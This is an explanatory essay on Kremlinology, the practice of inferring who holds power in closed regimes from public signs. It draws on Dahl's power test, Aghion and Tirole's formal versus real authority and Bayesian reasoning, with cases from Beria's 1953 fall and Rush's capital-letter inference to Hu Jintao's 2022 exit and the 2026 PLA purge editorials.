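# Kremlinology and how to infer who really holds power in closed regimes

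## What holding power means, and why closed regimes are hard to read

Kremlinology is the practice of inferring who holds power in a secretive regime from indirect public evidence. The name comes from the Kremlin, the Moscow fortress that housed the Soviet leadership, and dates from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union published little reliable information about how its leaders made decisions. Outsiders relied on visible signs, such as who stood where on the reviewing stand at a Red Square parade, whose portrait had come down, and how the party newspaper, *Pravda*, arranged its pages. Pekingology applies the same practice to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party, and analysts of North Korea work in much the same way. Sovietology was a wider field that also covered the Soviet economy, society and ideology.

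Two émigrés did much to start Kremlinology. Boris Nicolaevsky, a historian, was a Menshevik, one of the socialists whom the Bolsheviks had defeated and driven abroad. He pieced together feuds among the Soviet leaders from documents and party gossip. Franz Borkenau, an Austrian who had worked for the Communist International before he broke with communism, searched official Soviet statements for signs of such feuds. Governments then took up the work on a larger scale. American monitors translated Soviet broadcasts and newspapers, and analysts studied the translations at the CIA and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. One RAND analyst, Myron Rush, became known for an inference he drew from the capital letters in a job title. Germans mockingly called this kind of work *Kreml-Astrologie* ("Kremlin astrology"), and historians could check how far the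 CIA deserved the label only after the Soviet archives opened.

Scholars of the Soviet Union also disagreed about what sort of state it was. In the 1950s the political scientist Carl Friedrich outlined a "totalitarian model", in which the leader gave orders and subordinates carried them out without question. From the 1960s a revisionist school argued that ministries and party offices had some independence and that the centre often lost control of them. Under Friedrich's model the leader is nearly the only person worth watching, but if the revisionists were right, the leader's signature on a decree is weak evidence of who decided.

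### The party bodies

In the Soviet Union, a party congress met every few years and elected the Central Committee, which grew to several hundred officials and met for short sessions. The Central Committee elected two much smaller bodies, the Politburo and the Secretariat. The Politburo, called the Presidium from 1952 to 1966, usually had about a dozen full members and decided policy. The Secretariat ran the party's permanent staff and had a large say in appointments. The general secretary (called the first secretary from 1953 to 1966) headed the Secretariat and was usually, though not automatically, the country's leader. The state had its own offices, including a prime minister and a head of state whose duties were mostly ceremonial for long periods.

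Formally, each larger body chose the smaller one above it, but in practice the people at the top drew up the lists of candidates and the larger bodies approved them.

China has the same bodies, plus a Standing Committee inside the Politburo for the most senior leaders. It also has the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army. The commission's chairman need not be the party's general secretary, so an analyst of China must track at least two posts.

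Both parties kept the minutes of their top bodies secret, and both followed "democratic centralism", a rule that required members to support a decision in public once the party had made it. An outsider therefore sees a settled policy and a united leadership whether the meeting was a formality or a bitter argument.

### Formal and real authority

An organisation chart shows who has the right to decide. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish this right, which they call formal authority, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They note that shareholders have limited control over a board of directors, that top executives may dominate the board, and that these executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Similarly, they note that a country's president really controls only a small number of the executive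 branch's decisions.

Their explanation turns on information. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, some of them bad, and at first neither can tell which is which. With some effort the superior learns the facts with probability E, and the subordinate learns them with probability e. Three things can then happen:

- The superior knows the facts (probability E) and picks the project the superior likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends.
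- The superior does not know and the subordinate does (probability (1 − E) × e). The superior approves the subordinate's proposal, and the subordinate has real authority.
- Neither knows (probability (1 − E) × (1 − e)), and nothing happens.

In the second case, it makes sense for the superior to rubber-stamp the subordinate's choice. Suppose the superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α is a number above 0 and at most 1 that measures how far their interests agree. An ignorant superior who overrules the subordinate risks picking something harmful, and one who does nothing gets zero, so approving the subordinate's choice is the best option. The superior's expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the effort of finding things out.

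Suppose a ruler manages to study one question in ten (E = 0.1), while the ministers know their business nine times in ten (e = 0.9). The ministers then decide 81% of all questions and the ruler 10%, yet every decree carries the ruler's signature. Aghion and Tirole list the conditions that shift decisions to subordinates: too many subjects under one person, urgent decisions, several superiors who must agree before any of them can intervene, and a superior's reputation for leaving small things alone. Subordinates also show more initiative the less they expect the superior to check, which further increases their share of decisions. This is because the benefit of a little more effort at finding things out is proportional to (1 − E)b, where b is what the subordinate gains from a favourite project.

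A figurehead is a ruler who keeps formal authority but has lost real authority. The model covers only part of this, because its superior can always overrule subordinates. A busy ruler who approves nearly everything could still take back any single question by studying it. A ruler can lose that ability and become a figurehead in two ways. Subordinates may control everything the ruler reads and hears, so that E is close to zero and the ruler cannot raise it. Or the ruler may know what is going on but give an order that nobody carries out, a possibility the model leaves out. A busy ruler and either kind of figurehead can look the same from outside, because each may sign the same series of decrees.

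Obedience is an unreliable guide to power too. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man halts for fear of the gun, the sentry has power over him, but not if he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. Power in their sense requires that the two people want different things, that one complies, and that he does so for fear of a penalty. They add that a person's power has a limited scope. A traffic policeman has power over a citizen's driving but over little else. Likewise, the Politburo member who controls the police may have no say over the harvest.

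### Dahl's test

Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), treated power as a relation between people in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. In 1958 he turned this into a three-step test of whether a supposed "ruling elite" really rules.

1. Say exactly who the supposed ruler or ruling group is, so that evidence can count against the claim.
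2. Collect a fair sample of important decisions on which the supposed ruler wanted one thing and other plausible contenders wanted something else.
3. See whose preference prevailed. The claim stands only if the supposed ruler's did so regularly.

The second step matters most because it excludes all decisions on which everyone agreed. Those would have come out the same way whoever was in charge.

Dahl was criticising the sociologists C. Wright Mills, who had argued that a small elite ran the United States, and Floyd Hunter, who had said much the same of Atlanta. G. William Domhoff, a critic of Dahl, quotes Dahl's complaint that neither man had "seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases". Dahl also objected to a kind of argument that is familiar from the study of secretive governments. If the visible leaders turn out not to rule, the theorist can say that hidden leaders stand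 behind them, and if those turn out not to rule either, that another group stands behind them, so no evidence could ever disprove the theory.

Dahl then applied his approach to New Haven, Connecticut. He counted who got proposals adopted in urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people had the most influence in each, as Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*.

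Studying decisions may not be the only useful method. The older alternatives were to look at who holds the important posts, or to ask well-placed people who has influence. According to the *power structure research* page of Who Rules America?, Domhoff's website, later studies of Atlanta that combined reputations with decisions supported Hunter's findings, and the two methods identified the same people in other places as well. That is mildly encouraging for Kremlinologists, who mostly have only posts and reputations to study. But the researchers in Atlanta could interview anyone they liked, while in a closed regime the leader's own press office partly shapes the leader's reputation. In *Ruling Elite Theories and Research Methods*, a RAND study, Menges (1968) started from the worry that much political analysis rested on impressionistic claims about visible groups such as the military. Such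 claims are a problem in studying closed regimes because the regime manages which groups are visible.

Dahl's own test works less well in closed regimes. The analyst needs to know what each contender wanted before the decision, from evidence other than the result. If the only evidence of a leader's wishes is the policy that was adopted, the leader will always appear to have prevailed.

### Two things the test can miss

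Even with full minutes of every meeting, the test could go wrong, because people adjust what they do to the response they expect. Friedrich, who later described totalitarian rule, called this the "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. Suppose an agriculture minister would like to let farmers sell grain privately but expects the leader to treat the idea as treason. The minister drafts a plan for bigger state farms instead, and the leader approves it. The minutes show only that the minister proposed the plan and the leader approved it. There was no order or disagreement, so the case never enters Dahl's sample, although the leader's wishes decided the outcome.

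A perfect record of approvals is equally consistent with a leader whom everyone fears and one who has learned never to ask for anything the others would refuse. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of an American president who sends Congress only the bills that a majority will like. All of them pass, but this doesn't show that the president has power over Congress.

In 1953 Herbert Simon took up the problem of measuring influence when people act on the reactions they expect. If a minister writes a draft to suit the response he expects from the leader, that expectation causes the draft, even though the leader responds later. An observer who looks for causes among earlier events will get the direction of influence backwards. Observers can learn from wrong guesses, however. Bachrach and Baratz mention the person who grudgingly does what he thinks another wants and later finds out that he misread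 him. When a subordinate makes this mistake and the ruler retaliates, a preference that had been hidden becomes visible.

Dahl eventually changed his definition to allow for this. Baldwin notes that in 1976 Dahl adopted a version from his student Jack Nagel, in which A has power when A's preferences cause a change in what B does, even if A gives no command. Under that definition, the analyst has to find out whether policy would have been different if the ruler had wanted something different. That is hard to establish, but sometimes a ruler's known wishes change while most other things stay the same, and the analyst can see whether policy changes to match.

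The other gap is control of the agenda. Bachrach and Baratz argued in 1962 that Dahl had counted who could start or veto proposals but had ignored the power to stop a proposal from coming up at all. They called this "nondecision-making", the practice of confining actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A Politburo offers obvious opportunities for this, because somebody's staff prepares the papers and decides what goes on the agenda for Thursday's meeting. If the generals can keep the military budget off that agenda for ten years, they never win a vote on it, so they would have no power by Dahl's count. Baldwin thinks the criticism was somewhat unfair to Dahl, because it addressed only one of six measures of influence in his New Haven book, which also discusses suppressed issues. But the criticism still seems right as a warning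 against counting only open contests.

Someone determined to believe in a hidden ruler can explain away any contrary evidence by appealing to anticipated reactions or a managed agenda, which leads back to Dahl's endless series. Analysts can avoid this by saying in advance what they would see more often if the claim were true than if it were false.

### Weighing a sign

There is a standard rule for this, Bayes' rule in its odds form:

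posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an analyst would give before seeing the sign, and the posterior odds are the odds the analyst should give after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

In an invented example, a Politburo member misses a major parade, and an analyst wonders whether rivals have purged him, meaning forced him out for political reasons. Before the parade, the analyst put the chance of a purge at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The probability of missing the parade is 0.95 for a purged man and 0.05 for a man in good standing, who might be ill, traveling or at a family funeral. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, the posterior odds are 19 to 99, and the probability of a purge is 19/118, or about 16%.

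Among 10,000 such cases, 100 men have fallen, and 95 of them are missing from the stand. The other 9,900 are safe, but 5% of them, or 495, are missing too. Because safe men far outnumber fallen ones, only 95 of the 590 absentees have fallen. That is about 16%, much lower than most people expect.

If he had turned up, that would have been equally strong evidence against a purge. The ratio would have been 1/19, and the chance of a purge would have fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900.

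A second sign can change the estimate a lot if it is independent of the first. Suppose the man's name is also missing from an obituary that all his colleagues signed. If that omission is independent and also has a likelihood ratio of 19, the probability of a purge rises to about 78%. But a man who is ill in hospital may well miss both the parade and the signing. If a man who missed the parade for an innocent reason would be missing from the obituary 60% of the time, the second ratio is only 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, and the probability rises only to 23%. Three newspapers reporting the same absence add even less.

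Some of the most conspicuous evidence in a closed regime has a ratio close to 1. A unanimous vote for the leader's proposal is nearly certain whether the leader dominates the Politburo or is a figurehead reading out what others have agreed, so it should not shift the estimate, however often it happens. For signs that do discriminate, analysts are most likely to lack the probability of seeing the sign when the leader is in no trouble, which was 0.05 in the example. If it were 0.01, the same absence would have put the chance of a purge at 49%, and if it were 0.2, at under 5%. To estimate this probability, analysts have to count how often leaders who were in no trouble stayed away, which they can't learn by studying purges.

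## Reading appearances, photographs and rank order

Counting how often safe leaders stayed away was mostly clerical work, and Kremlinologists did a great deal of it. Thane Gustafson, who ran a Soviet research project at Georgetown University, described the technique in the Los Angeles Times' *Focus on Succession* with a phrase from American football: "three yards and a cloud of dust". He meant the slow comparison of small differences in how Soviet newspapers and television covered the leaders. Very little of this material was secret. The procedure went roughly like this:

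1. Record each public occasion: who came, where each person stood, the order of names in the next day's newspapers, whose portraits hung in the streets, and who was missing.
2. Work out the normal pattern from many such occasions, including how often each person breaks it for no political reason.
3. When someone departs from the pattern, list the possible causes before choosing one.
4. Look for a second sign that does not share a cause with the first, and return to the record whenever the regime announces something.

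The best-known place to watch Soviet leaders was the Lenin Mausoleum, the tomb on Red Square from which they reviewed parades. After Stalin's death, *Time* magazine asked who stood nearest the centre and who waved to the crowd. One May Day, only Nikita Khrushchev, the party secretary, waved. Published lists of names were more useful, because somebody had to approve the order. A precedence list is this official order, whether of names, seats or places in a line. Stalin's name had always come first. After he died in March 1953, the lists began with Georgy Malenkov, the prime minister, followed by Lavrenty Beria, the police chief, and Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. American analysts watched China in the same way, and by March 1955 their files included the CIA's *Order of Precedence of Chinese Communist Leaders* (1955).

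Portraits could change faster than lists. Malcolm Toon, a former American ambassador to Moscow, recalled a night in 1964 when the embassy posted officers around the city to watch portraits go up for a celebration. At about six o'clock the officer in Red Square saw workers raise a big portrait of Khrushchev. About an hour later he saw it come down, because Khrushchev's colleagues had removed him from power. The White House complained that the embassy had not predicted this, and Toon replied that Khrushchev hadn't known either.

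Analysts also watched who chaired a dead leader's funeral commission. Yuri Andropov chaired Leonid Brezhnev's in 1982, Konstantin Chernenko chaired Andropov's in 1984, and Mikhail Gorbachev chaired Chernenko's in 1985. Each became general secretary within days, and Gorbachev within hours, so analysts had little warning. Khrushchev had chaired Stalin's commission in March 1953, but inferring from this that he would lead would have seemed wrong that spring, when Malenkov headed the lists. Khrushchev had overtaken him by 1955.

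A name missing from a list is informative only if the reader knows the person would normally be on it. At the State Department, Donald Graves kept track of prominent Soviet officials on more than 1,600 index cards, which held what the American government knew about them. American officials relied on the cards through the 1970s and 1980s. Graves, whom a 1982 *Washington Post* profile called "Mr. X", had edited a survey of the Soviet press at the CIA for a decade, and he headed the internal affairs branch of the Moscow embassy's political section from 1974 to 1976.

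### Beria's missed opera

On the evening of 27 June 1953, the Soviet leaders arrived unannounced at the Bolshoi Theatre for a new opera, *The Decembrists*. According to Time's *Purge of the Purger*, people in the audience counted the leaders in the state box and noticed that Beria was missing. The next morning's newspapers named the twelve leaders present and did not mention him. Foreign diplomats had also seen tanks and truckloads of soldiers on a main road at about five on the afternoon of the 27th.

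The first American reading, in the CIA's *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1953) of 30 June, led with a minister named Malyshev rather than with Beria. Malyshev had sat in the box at the opera with eleven of the party Presidium's fourteen members, counting alternates, who had no vote. The CIA inferred that he had replaced Leonid Melnikov, an alternate who had just lost his post as party chief in Ukraine. In fact, the seat went to Melnikov's successor in Ukraine. The CIA added that the absence of Beria and of Mir Jafar Bagirov, another alternate, "may also prove significant", but suggested that Bagirov might simply be at home in Azerbaijan, where he headed the government.

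An observer that night could have explained Beria's empty seat in at least six ways:

- He was ill.
- He was out of Moscow.
- He was working. East German workers had risen ten days earlier, and he was responsible for security.
- He had quarrelled with the others and refused to sit with them.
- His colleagues had demoted or arrested him.
- He was moving against his colleagues, and the troops on the road were his.

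On 8 July the CIA noted that top Soviet leaders had often missed even occasions of state, so Beria's absence from the opera was only modest evidence that he had fallen. By then a rumour of his disgrace was going round Moscow. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador, had heard it from a diplomat he considered very reliable, but he warned that it might have arisen solely from the missed opera. If so, it added no new evidence. The tanks were a better second sign because they did not depend on who was seated at the opera. They had headed towards the district where Beria lived, but many other leaders lived there too.

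On 10 July the party announced that it had expelled Beria as an enemy of the people and that he would stand trial, which ruled out illness, travel and overwork as explanations for his absence. The Spectator's *Where is Beria?* pointed out that the announcement omitted how he had been arrested and where he was, and some journalists came to believe that he had escaped abroad. On 8 August the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, confirmed the decree dismissing him and revealed its date, 26 June. His colleagues had therefore moved against him by the day before the opera, so he almost certainly did not stay away by choice. The escape stories lasted until December, when the government announced that it had executed him, although the CIA's *Purge of L.P. Beria* (1954) cautioned that this too rested entirely on official Soviet sources.

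Outsiders could not tell from any of this who had removed Beria. Time collected two American headlines from the day after the announcement. According to one, the purge had decided the power battle in Malenkov's favour; according to the other, it imperilled him and Molotov was rising. The CIA thought Malenkov had gained, probably with help from Khrushchev and the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin. Deutscher (1953), in *The Kremlin Triumvirs*, saw a counterblow by Stalinist diehards against reformers. In London, the Commonwealth Relations Office's *Downfall of Beria* (1953) called the evidence "fragmentary and conflicting" and offered only speculation. The line-up at the Bolshoi could not have settled the question, because everyone who might plausibly have removed Beria was sitting in the same box. According to a later account, Babel's *71 years ago the bloody Soviet KGB leader Lavrentiy Beria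 lost his*, Khrushchev and Malenkov arranged the plot, and generals arrested Beria at a Presidium meeting.

Rank order had given no warning either. In 1954 the CIA's analysts noticed that Beria had slipped slightly in the rankings in late 1952, but he rose to second place after Stalin's death and appeared to be at the height of his power when he missed the opera. The CIA's *The Beria Purge and Subsequent Soviet Policy* (1953) described one possible earlier sign, also noticed in retrospect. The authorities had called a party congress for 25 May in Georgia, where Beria had just installed his followers, and then postponed it without explanation.

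The missed opera was more useful for dating the fall than for predicting it. Once Bohlen knew that Beria was under arrest, he dated the fall to 27 June or immediately before. The CIA recorded his estimate on 12 July, nearly a month before Moscow published the date of the decree. Bagirov had also lost his posts by late July, but that doesn't prove he missed the opera because he was in trouble. The CIA's innocent explanation may have been correct for that evening.

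### What makes a sign worth reading

Seating plans and lists of names are informative in a country like the Soviet Union because a central office decides them and insiders depend on them. A commentary from 1953, now in the Marxists Internet Archive, noted that Moscow had sent the item about the opera to newspapers across Russia, which was unusual for such minor news. A party secretary in Siberia who went on praising Beria would have been in danger, so he needed to read the list as closely as any foreigner did. Shuffling the names at random could have confused the CIA, but it would also have confused the regime's own officials. Central control extended even to graves. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Historic Cemeteries*, burial at Novodevichy, only the fourth most prestigious site in Moscow, needed a decision by the Politburo.

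Alphabetical order removes most of this information, and Brezhnev's leadership used it routinely. In April 1966, however, Brezhnev read out the new eleven-man Politburo in a different order from the official alphabetical list. The New Zealand Press Association's *Russian Seniorities Studied* reported that observers in Moscow cautioned against making too much of this. But they noticed that Andrei Kirilenko came before Dmitry Polyansky, who had served longer, and that Alexander Shelepin, whom many considered a rising star, had not moved up. Brezhnev had read the junior, non-voting members strictly by seniority, which made the departure from seniority among the full members more interesting.

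The later careers of these men allow a rough test of rank order. Of the first five men Brezhnev named after himself, three left the Politburo alive before he died in 1982. Of the last five, four did. Excluding resignations officially attributed to ill health, the figures are two and three. The difference is one man either way, and Arvid Pelshe, whom Brezhnev named last, was still in office when Brezhnev died. Specific departures from the expected order were better predictors. Shelepin left in 1975 and Polyansky in 1976, while Kirilenko stayed until after Brezhnev's death. But these few men come from one list and were chosen with hindsight, and they are far too few to give a likelihood ratio for rank order in general.

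Photographs have the further problem that someone may have altered them. Knight (1993), in *Beria*, reproduces a touched-up portrait of him from around 1950, and Soviet retouchers went much further than flattery. After Stalin had his police chief Nikolai Yezhov shot in 1940, they removed Yezhov from a picture in which he had walked beside Stalin along a canal. An analyst who has only the later version will learn that Yezhov was never there. One who has kept both learns that he is in disgrace, which is a good reason to keep old newspapers. A doctored picture can also advertise a rank that its subject doesn't have. On 10 March 1953 *Pravda* printed Malenkov standing with Stalin and Mao Zedong, after someone had cut other people out of a group photograph from 1950. Four days later Malenkov gave up his place in the party Secretariat. (Researchers now use computers to measure who appears in such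 photographs, but a program that counts faces will count a doctored one too.)

Even a genuine picture can be staged to mislead. In July 1953 the Hungarian leader Mátyás Rákosi gave a speech with several men present who had just lost seats in the Politburo or the cabinet. The CIA judged that the organisers had probably planned this show of unity to calm the party's confused members. A public appearance is much better evidence that someone is not under arrest than of how much influence he has. Amid rumours that month that Marshal Georgy Zhukov was in custody, Soviet newspapers listed him among the guests at a Mongolian embassy reception. The CIA's *Chronology of Recent Events in the Soviet Orbit* (1953) counted that against the rumours.

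Frequent appearances are also weak evidence of good health. The CIA reviewed Stalin's last months and found he had been unusually active, with at least four interviews with foreigners, the 7 November ceremony and a visit to the Bolshoi in January 1953. He received the Indian ambassador on 17 February and collapsed about two weeks later. Absences can mislead in the other direction, as Kim Jong Un has disappeared from view for weeks at a time and returned still ruling North Korea.

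### Hu Jintao's exit

Most of these difficulties come from having too little to look at. But when attendants led Hu Jintao out of the closing session of the Chinese Communist Party's congress in October 2022, the world's press filmed this striking departure from protocol at close range, and people still could not agree on what it meant. Hu, who was 79 and had led the party until 2012, had been sitting beside his successor, Xi Jinping. The organisers had let reporters into the hall shortly before this.

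Several cameras caught parts of Hu Jintao's exit from the 2022 party congress. A photograph in The Japan News' *Former Chinese President Hu’s sudden exit from party congress continues to raise* (2022) shows Li Zhanshu, a senior leader next to Hu, taking documents from him. Ramirez and Chen (2022) describe Xi holding papers down on the desk as Hu tried to grab them, and Hu patting Premier Li Keqiang's shoulder on the way out while most of his colleagues stared ahead. The BBC's *Hu Jintao* (2022) describes longer footage in which Li Zhanshu moved to help Hu and Wang Huning, another senior leader, pulled Li back. The state news agency Xinhua then said on Twitter that Hu had insisted on attending while recuperating, had felt unwell and was now much better.

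An Associated Press article in The Independent, *Questions swirl after China's former leader Hu leaves event* (2022), listed the rival explanations for Hu's exit as a health crisis, an attempted protest and a purge by Xi. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *A former Chinese leader was ushered out, leaving many questions* raised another possibility, that it was a scripted gesture for the cameras.

Hu had needed an official's help to walk in on the first day, which makes illness a more likely explanation for his exit. Illness is often sudden and can happen in front of cameras, so it could also explain why he left so abruptly and publicly, which the BBC had questioned. A confused old man would be about as likely as an angry one to tussle over the papers.

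Some who interpreted Hu's exit as a protest suggested that he was upset because his protégés had lost their places in the top leadership (VOA, 2022). In *Analyzing Hu Jintao's Early Exit From the 20th Party Congress Closing Ceremony* (2022), SinoInsider replied that Hu almost certainly knew about the reshuffle beforehand and so had no sudden reason to be upset. This is a good argument against a spontaneous outburst but a weaker one against a planned protest, since Hu could have waited for the cameras.

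Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, thought the most important thing was that the organisers of such a carefully rehearsed meeting let Hu's exit happen in front of the media. That supports a deliberate humiliation only if they could choose the timing. Xinhua posted on Twitter, which the Chinese authorities block, and this also suggests that it was answering foreigners. In 1953, by contrast, Moscow sent the list of names from the Bolshoi to provincial newspapers, where local officials would see it. The delegates in the hall certainly saw Hu leave, but a leadership that wanted the whole party to draw a lesson from it had better ways to spread the news.

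In December 2022, Chinese state television showed Hu Jintao, with an attendant beside him, at the farewell ceremony for his predecessor, Jiang Zemin. The footage made it very unlikely that Xi Jinping had arrested Hu. It gave little evidence of whether illness, protest or humiliation explained Hu's exit from the party congress that October, because he could have attended the ceremony in any of those cases.

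## Reading changes of wording in the official press

Leaders in Moscow could use *Pravda* to reach provincial officials who scanned it for missing names. Esoteric communication places a political message in public text so that insiders notice it and ordinary readers do not. Soviet leaders needed it because they could not campaign. The party had banned factions in 1921, and openly asking officials for support against a colleague counted as "anti-party" activity. After Stalin's death, however, the contenders badly needed backers. Rush (1957), in the RAND study *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession*, argued that power had spread appreciably beyond the top leadership.

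A rival who placed a hint in a newspaper could reach thousands of officials on the same morning without having to trust people to pass it on by word of mouth, and he could deny that it meant anything. *A Neglected Source of Evidence*, Rush's 1958 article for a CIA journal, traced the habit of hinting in print to the years when the Bolsheviks wrote under tsarist censorship. Others called such writing "Aesopian", after the author of the fables. Zagoria's *Talmudism and Communist Communications* (1962) described it as a figurative language in which Communists addressed other Communists.

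Hidden messages can come from the leader as well as from a faction. According to Rush, the most important ones in Stalin's last years were Stalin's own cryptic pronouncements, from which his subordinates had to work out what he wanted.

### The telegram from New Zealand

On 3 November 1955 Soviet newspapers published a telegram from Keith Holyoake, New Zealand's deputy prime minister, which addressed Khrushchev as "general secretary". That had been Stalin's title, and Khrushchev was only "first secretary". Holyoake had made a mistake, but Rush thought it odd that the Soviet press had publicised it.

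His hypothesis was that Khrushchev was using the mistake in an effort to acquire Stalin's old office and the powers that went with it. Rush deduced two things from this that he could check. Stalin's title should have been a highly sensitive subject since his death, and Khrushchev's own title should have been even more sensitive. A few weeks in the files produced five discoveries:

1. Stalin's obituaries had not mentioned that he was general secretary.
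2. Soviet newspapers had not mentioned the title once in the two and a half years between his death and the telegram.
3. Soviet reference works published since his death disagreed about whether he had held the post until he died or given it up in October 1952.
4. A few weeks after the telegram, the party journal *Kommunist* mentioned his time as general secretary, for the first time since his death.
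5. *Pravda* had changed Khrushchev's title from *pervi sekretar* ("first secretary") to *Pervi sekretar*, with a capital letter.

Rush's *Esoteric Communication in Soviet Politics* (1959) dates the capital letter to 27 May 1955, five months before the telegram. Rush concluded that the change magnified Khrushchev's authority, but conceded that the disproportion between this conclusion and the evidence for it "could hardly be greater".

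Rush then counted several later events as confirmation. The Central Committee had elected Khrushchev "first secretary" in 1953, but in February 1956 it elected him "First secretary", with a capital F. When Khrushchev also became prime minister in March 1958, he put his party title first, whereas Stalin and Malenkov had put the government title first when they held both kinds of post. Rush took this as a sign that Khrushchev still meant to keep the party apparatus supreme.

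### How good was the inference?

Rush held that no inference from wording is possible without an assessment of the political situation. He rejected a reviewer's suggestion that analysts could draw conclusions from the words alone and then compare them with conclusions from other evidence. The capital letter in Khrushchev's title in May 1955 was informative, as it would not have been in a museum director's title, because Khrushchev had recently helped to bring down Malenkov and was plausibly after more power.

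The rule is sensible, but it means that the wording and the assessment are not independent evidence. An analyst who already believes that Khrushchev is grabbing power will see the capital letter as part of the grab. That belief belongs in the prior odds, and letting it raise the likelihood ratio too would count it twice.

Rush imagined a specialist taking the telegram to a generalist at an intelligence agency in December 1955. The generalist believes that Khrushchev is content to be the spokesman of a collective leadership. This view has decent grounds, since Khrushchev's colleagues show him no special deference in front of Western officials and he lacks a dictator's self-control. Rush thought the generalist should either find another plausible explanation for the telegram or hold the view with less confidence. This seems right if Soviet editors rarely let such mistakes through, but the generalist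 would not need to explain the telegram if they did so every month. Rush did not report how often foreigners got a Soviet leader's title wrong or what editors usually did about it.

A more general worry is that an analyst who searches long enough will always find a change. If an analyst could check 40 features of the Soviet press, and each independently had a 5% chance of changing for an innocent reason in a given half-year, the chance of finding at least one such change would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Even if a power struggle were certain to produce a change, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.87, or about 1.15. For a single feature named in advance, the ratio could be as high as 1/0.05, or 20.

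Rush's search falls somewhere between these. He named two job titles in advance, which ruled out most of the newspaper. But he did not say what kind of change he expected, and he wrote that a searcher need not foresee "the particular discovery which actually turns up". Both the silence about Stalin's title and *Kommunist*'s decision to break it supported the hypothesis.

Editors also make innocent changes. Rush acknowledged that a third form, "First Secretary" with two capitals, had appeared twice within a few days, but he drew no conclusion from it. Its appearance suggests that the editors were not perfectly consistent even about the most sensitive title in the country. The change of 27 May is less likely to have been careless, because *Pravda* kept to it. It might still have been a new house style, which could be tested by checking whether *Pravda* began to capitalise other officials' titles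 that week. The Central Committee's use of the capital nine months later is weaker evidence than Rush thought, since it may only have followed the established style. He also took the 1956 wording from *Pravda* and the 1953 wording from a book of party resolutions, which may have had different rules about capitals.

Rush said that his hypothesis would have been less credible if the press had treated Stalin's title the same way after his death as before, or if nobody had tampered with Khrushchev's. The first condition poses some difficulty for him, because he remarked in the same article that Soviet publications had usually called Stalin "secretary", not "general secretary", during his lifetime. The newspapers' silence about the title after 1953 therefore partly continued old practice, although one would still expect long obituaries to mention the office from which Stalin had risen to power.

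The hypothesis would also have been weaker if the telegram had come from Khrushchev's enemies. Printing his name next to Stalin's title would have been a very effective way for a rival to alarm the Central Committee. Esoteric messages are unsigned, and Rush assumed that Khrushchev was behind this one.

The prediction did well if it meant that Khrushchev would dominate his colleagues, but failed if it meant that he would take Stalin's title, since he never became general secretary. His dominance was worth predicting, because many observers in 1955 took him for a mere spokesman. Rush's RAND study is dated 20 March 1957, three months before Khrushchev defeated an attempt by Malenkov, Molotov and others to remove him, so Rush was not simply fitting clues to a known result. But his is the most famous case of the method partly because he was right, and we can't tell from it how many other analysts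 found a suggestive capital letter and were wrong.

### Reading charges against the fallen

Regimes publish the most official language when they explain why they have destroyed one of their own leaders. Rush cited an earlier study of such language, *Ritual of Liquidation* (1954) by Nathan Leites and Elsa Bernaut, which examined the Moscow trials of 1936 to 1938. Old Bolsheviks had confessed there to spying, sabotage and murder plots, much of it absurd. Leites and Bernaut read the trials as a ritual in which prosecutors and defendants shared a code. In Bolshevik doctrine, a man who opposed the correct policy "objectively" helped the enemy, whatever he intended. Calling him a "spy" could therefore restate his political offence as a common crime that any factory worker would understand.

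This helps explain some strange testimony. Nikolai Bukharin, once a leading party theorist, accepted responsibility in 1938 for all the crimes of the "bloc" he supposedly belonged to, but he denied that he had spied or had planned to kill Lenin. An insider could take this as an admission that he had opposed Stalin and a denial of everything else. The code explains the form of the confessions better than why people made them. Khrushchev told the party congress in 1956 that interrogators had tortured officials into confessing.

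If an official charge can be a coded version of the real complaint, an analyst may try to decode it. K. Tristan Tang did this in January 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. On 24 January, China's defence ministry had announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, ran an editorial about them, as it had in October 2025 about He Weidong, another vice-chairman, and eight other fallen officers. *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* (Tang, 2026) compares the two editorials and lists seven differences. The "chairman responsibility system" in the table is the rule that gives Xi, as the commission's chairman, the final say over the military.

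| Subject | He Weidong and others, October 2025 | Zhang and Liu, January 2026 | Tang's inference about Zhang and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal failings | Abandoned their mission, lost party principles, lost belief, betrayed loyalty | None of these phrases | Private gain may not have driven the purge |
| Politics in the army | Damaged its "political ecology" | Damaged this and the political building of the army | They put military effectiveness above political control |
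| Chairman responsibility system | "Undermined" it | "Trampled" and undermined it | They defied Xi directly |
| Reputation | Damaged the image of senior cadres | Damaged the image and authority of the commission's leadership | Their disagreement with Xi was widely known in the army |
| Combat capability | No charge | Severe damage | Their results fell short |
| Trust | Betrayed trust | Betrayed trust and a heavy responsibility | Xi had relied on Zhang to improve training |
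| Wider harm | To the party's cause, national defence and the military | To the party, the state and the military | They held back preparations to take Taiwan |

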